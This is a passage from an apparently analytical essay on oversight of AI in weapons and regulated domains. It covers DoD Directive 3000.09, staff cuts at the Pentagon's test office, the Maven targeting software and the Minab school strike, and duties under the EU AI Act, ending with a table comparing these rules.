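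Systems that an operator supervises are exempt from this review when they defend a base or a crewed ship against missile attacks that leave little time to react, as Patriot and Aegis do. The exemption means the strongest check doesn't cover the cases with the best-documented failures, though it is understandable because such defences have existed for decades and need to fire quickly. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for weapons that do need it, in cases of urgent military need.

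The directive covers software changes better than training. Any change made after the first operational test must undergo appropriate testing to ensure it has not damaged critical safety features. The services must also watch for changes in the operating environment that call for new tests. Patriot's move from a mobile war in Europe to fixed sites in Saudi Arabia would have been such a change.

All of this may already be out of date. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a rushed revision would weaken the safeguards. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including attacks that follow from an AI's targeting recommendations. The deadline passed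 in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can rely on for details.

The memorandum could also help operators. Small Wars Journal lists a new curriculum for national security staff on the capabilities and limitations of AI, as well as standard methods for testing high-security AI systems. A general course can teach people that AI makes mistakes, but a crew would still need to be told about the particular mistakes of the system it uses.

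### Cuts to the test office

The directive requires DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, to judge whether autonomous weapons have met the standards for realistic testing. DOT&E also repeatedly reported over a decade that Patriot training was inadequate. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support.

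Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services do run most of the tests themselves, and the order didn't stop them. DOT&E is valuable because it is independent of the pressure to get a programme into service on time. With half the people, it will have to send fewer observers or look at fewer programmes. Weaknesses in how people and machines work together are among the hardest to find, so they seem the most likely to go unrecorded. It is too soon to know whether this has happened.

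### Maven and the school in Minab

Maven is Palantir software that helps US forces find and choose targets. It became the subject of an intense dispute during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

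Press accounts citing American officials list old intelligence about the site, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI as causes. Outsiders cannot examine the officials' evidence, and some of the officials may have an interest in blaming the software or the people who used it.

Palantir denies that its product was responsible. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports the company as saying there is no evidence of a fault in the software. That could be true even if the press accounts are right, because a program can work as designed and still pass on an out-of-date record.

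Maven reportedly used Claude, a model made by Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A developer that cannot find out how its model was used can hardly warn the users about that use.

The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this, but it had not released them by 26 November. Until it does, nobody can say whether Minab, like the Patriot shootdowns, was a case of a known weakness that never reached the operators. Showing that would require evidence that someone had recorded the problem beforehand and that the people approving targets had not heard about it.

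The pace shows how hard it would be to act on a warning. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked at once, and planners had probably prepared some targets before the war, so the average is not the time anyone spent on a particular strike. But even with a general instruction to be careful, teams would still need recent images and someone to examine them to check whether a building had become a school.

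Directive 3000.09 may not cover software like Maven, because the directive applies to weapon systems and Maven recommends targets to people who then choose the weapon. CSIS argues that the whole chain from detection to strike should count as a weapon system, which would require a new definition of the term.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the fullest set of duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

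Article 13 requires the provider to supply clear instructions for use that include the system's accuracy, its limitations, and any known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider therefore could not omit a known weakness on the ground that users did not need to know about it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. This awareness probably does not help much, since a general warning did little for the students in Berlin.

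Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though the deployer decides for itself what training is enough. The deployer must also monitor the system and, if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. These duties go further than any the US Army had when a test showed that Patriot crews were badly trained.

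None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and a year later for AI built into regulated products. Days before the first deadline, the EU postponed both dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The EU's reason was that organisations were struggling to implement the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendments also revised a separate duty on providers and deployers to make their staff literate in AI.

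Even if the Act applied today, it would not address much of the trouble described earlier. It excludes systems used only for military purposes. It classifies AI used for legal research as high-risk when the user is a judge but not when the user is a lawyer, so these articles would not cover most of the people in Charlotin's database.

The rules divide up the five steps from a test to the operator very differently:

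| Rule or practice | Steps it covers | Steps it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | Found and reported, by the developer | Assigned, taught and usable |
| Court rules on citations | Assigned, to whoever signs the filing; usable, because the check is simple | Taught, which is up to law firms and reaches few people who represent themselves |
| FDA labelling for devices | Reported, to the clinician | Taught and usable, which depend on the hospital |
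| US exemption for clinical software | Reported and usable, if the doctor can review the reasons in time | Found, since the FDA does not review the software first; assigned and taught |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Found, assigned and taught | Reported, since no deadline links a test finding to a new course; usable, beyond a requirement for clear displays |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Reported, to the deployer | Assigned and taught |
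| AI Act, Article 14 | Usable, through the design | Taught |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Assigned and taught, by the deployer | Found, except through the deployer's own monitoring; any standard for the training |
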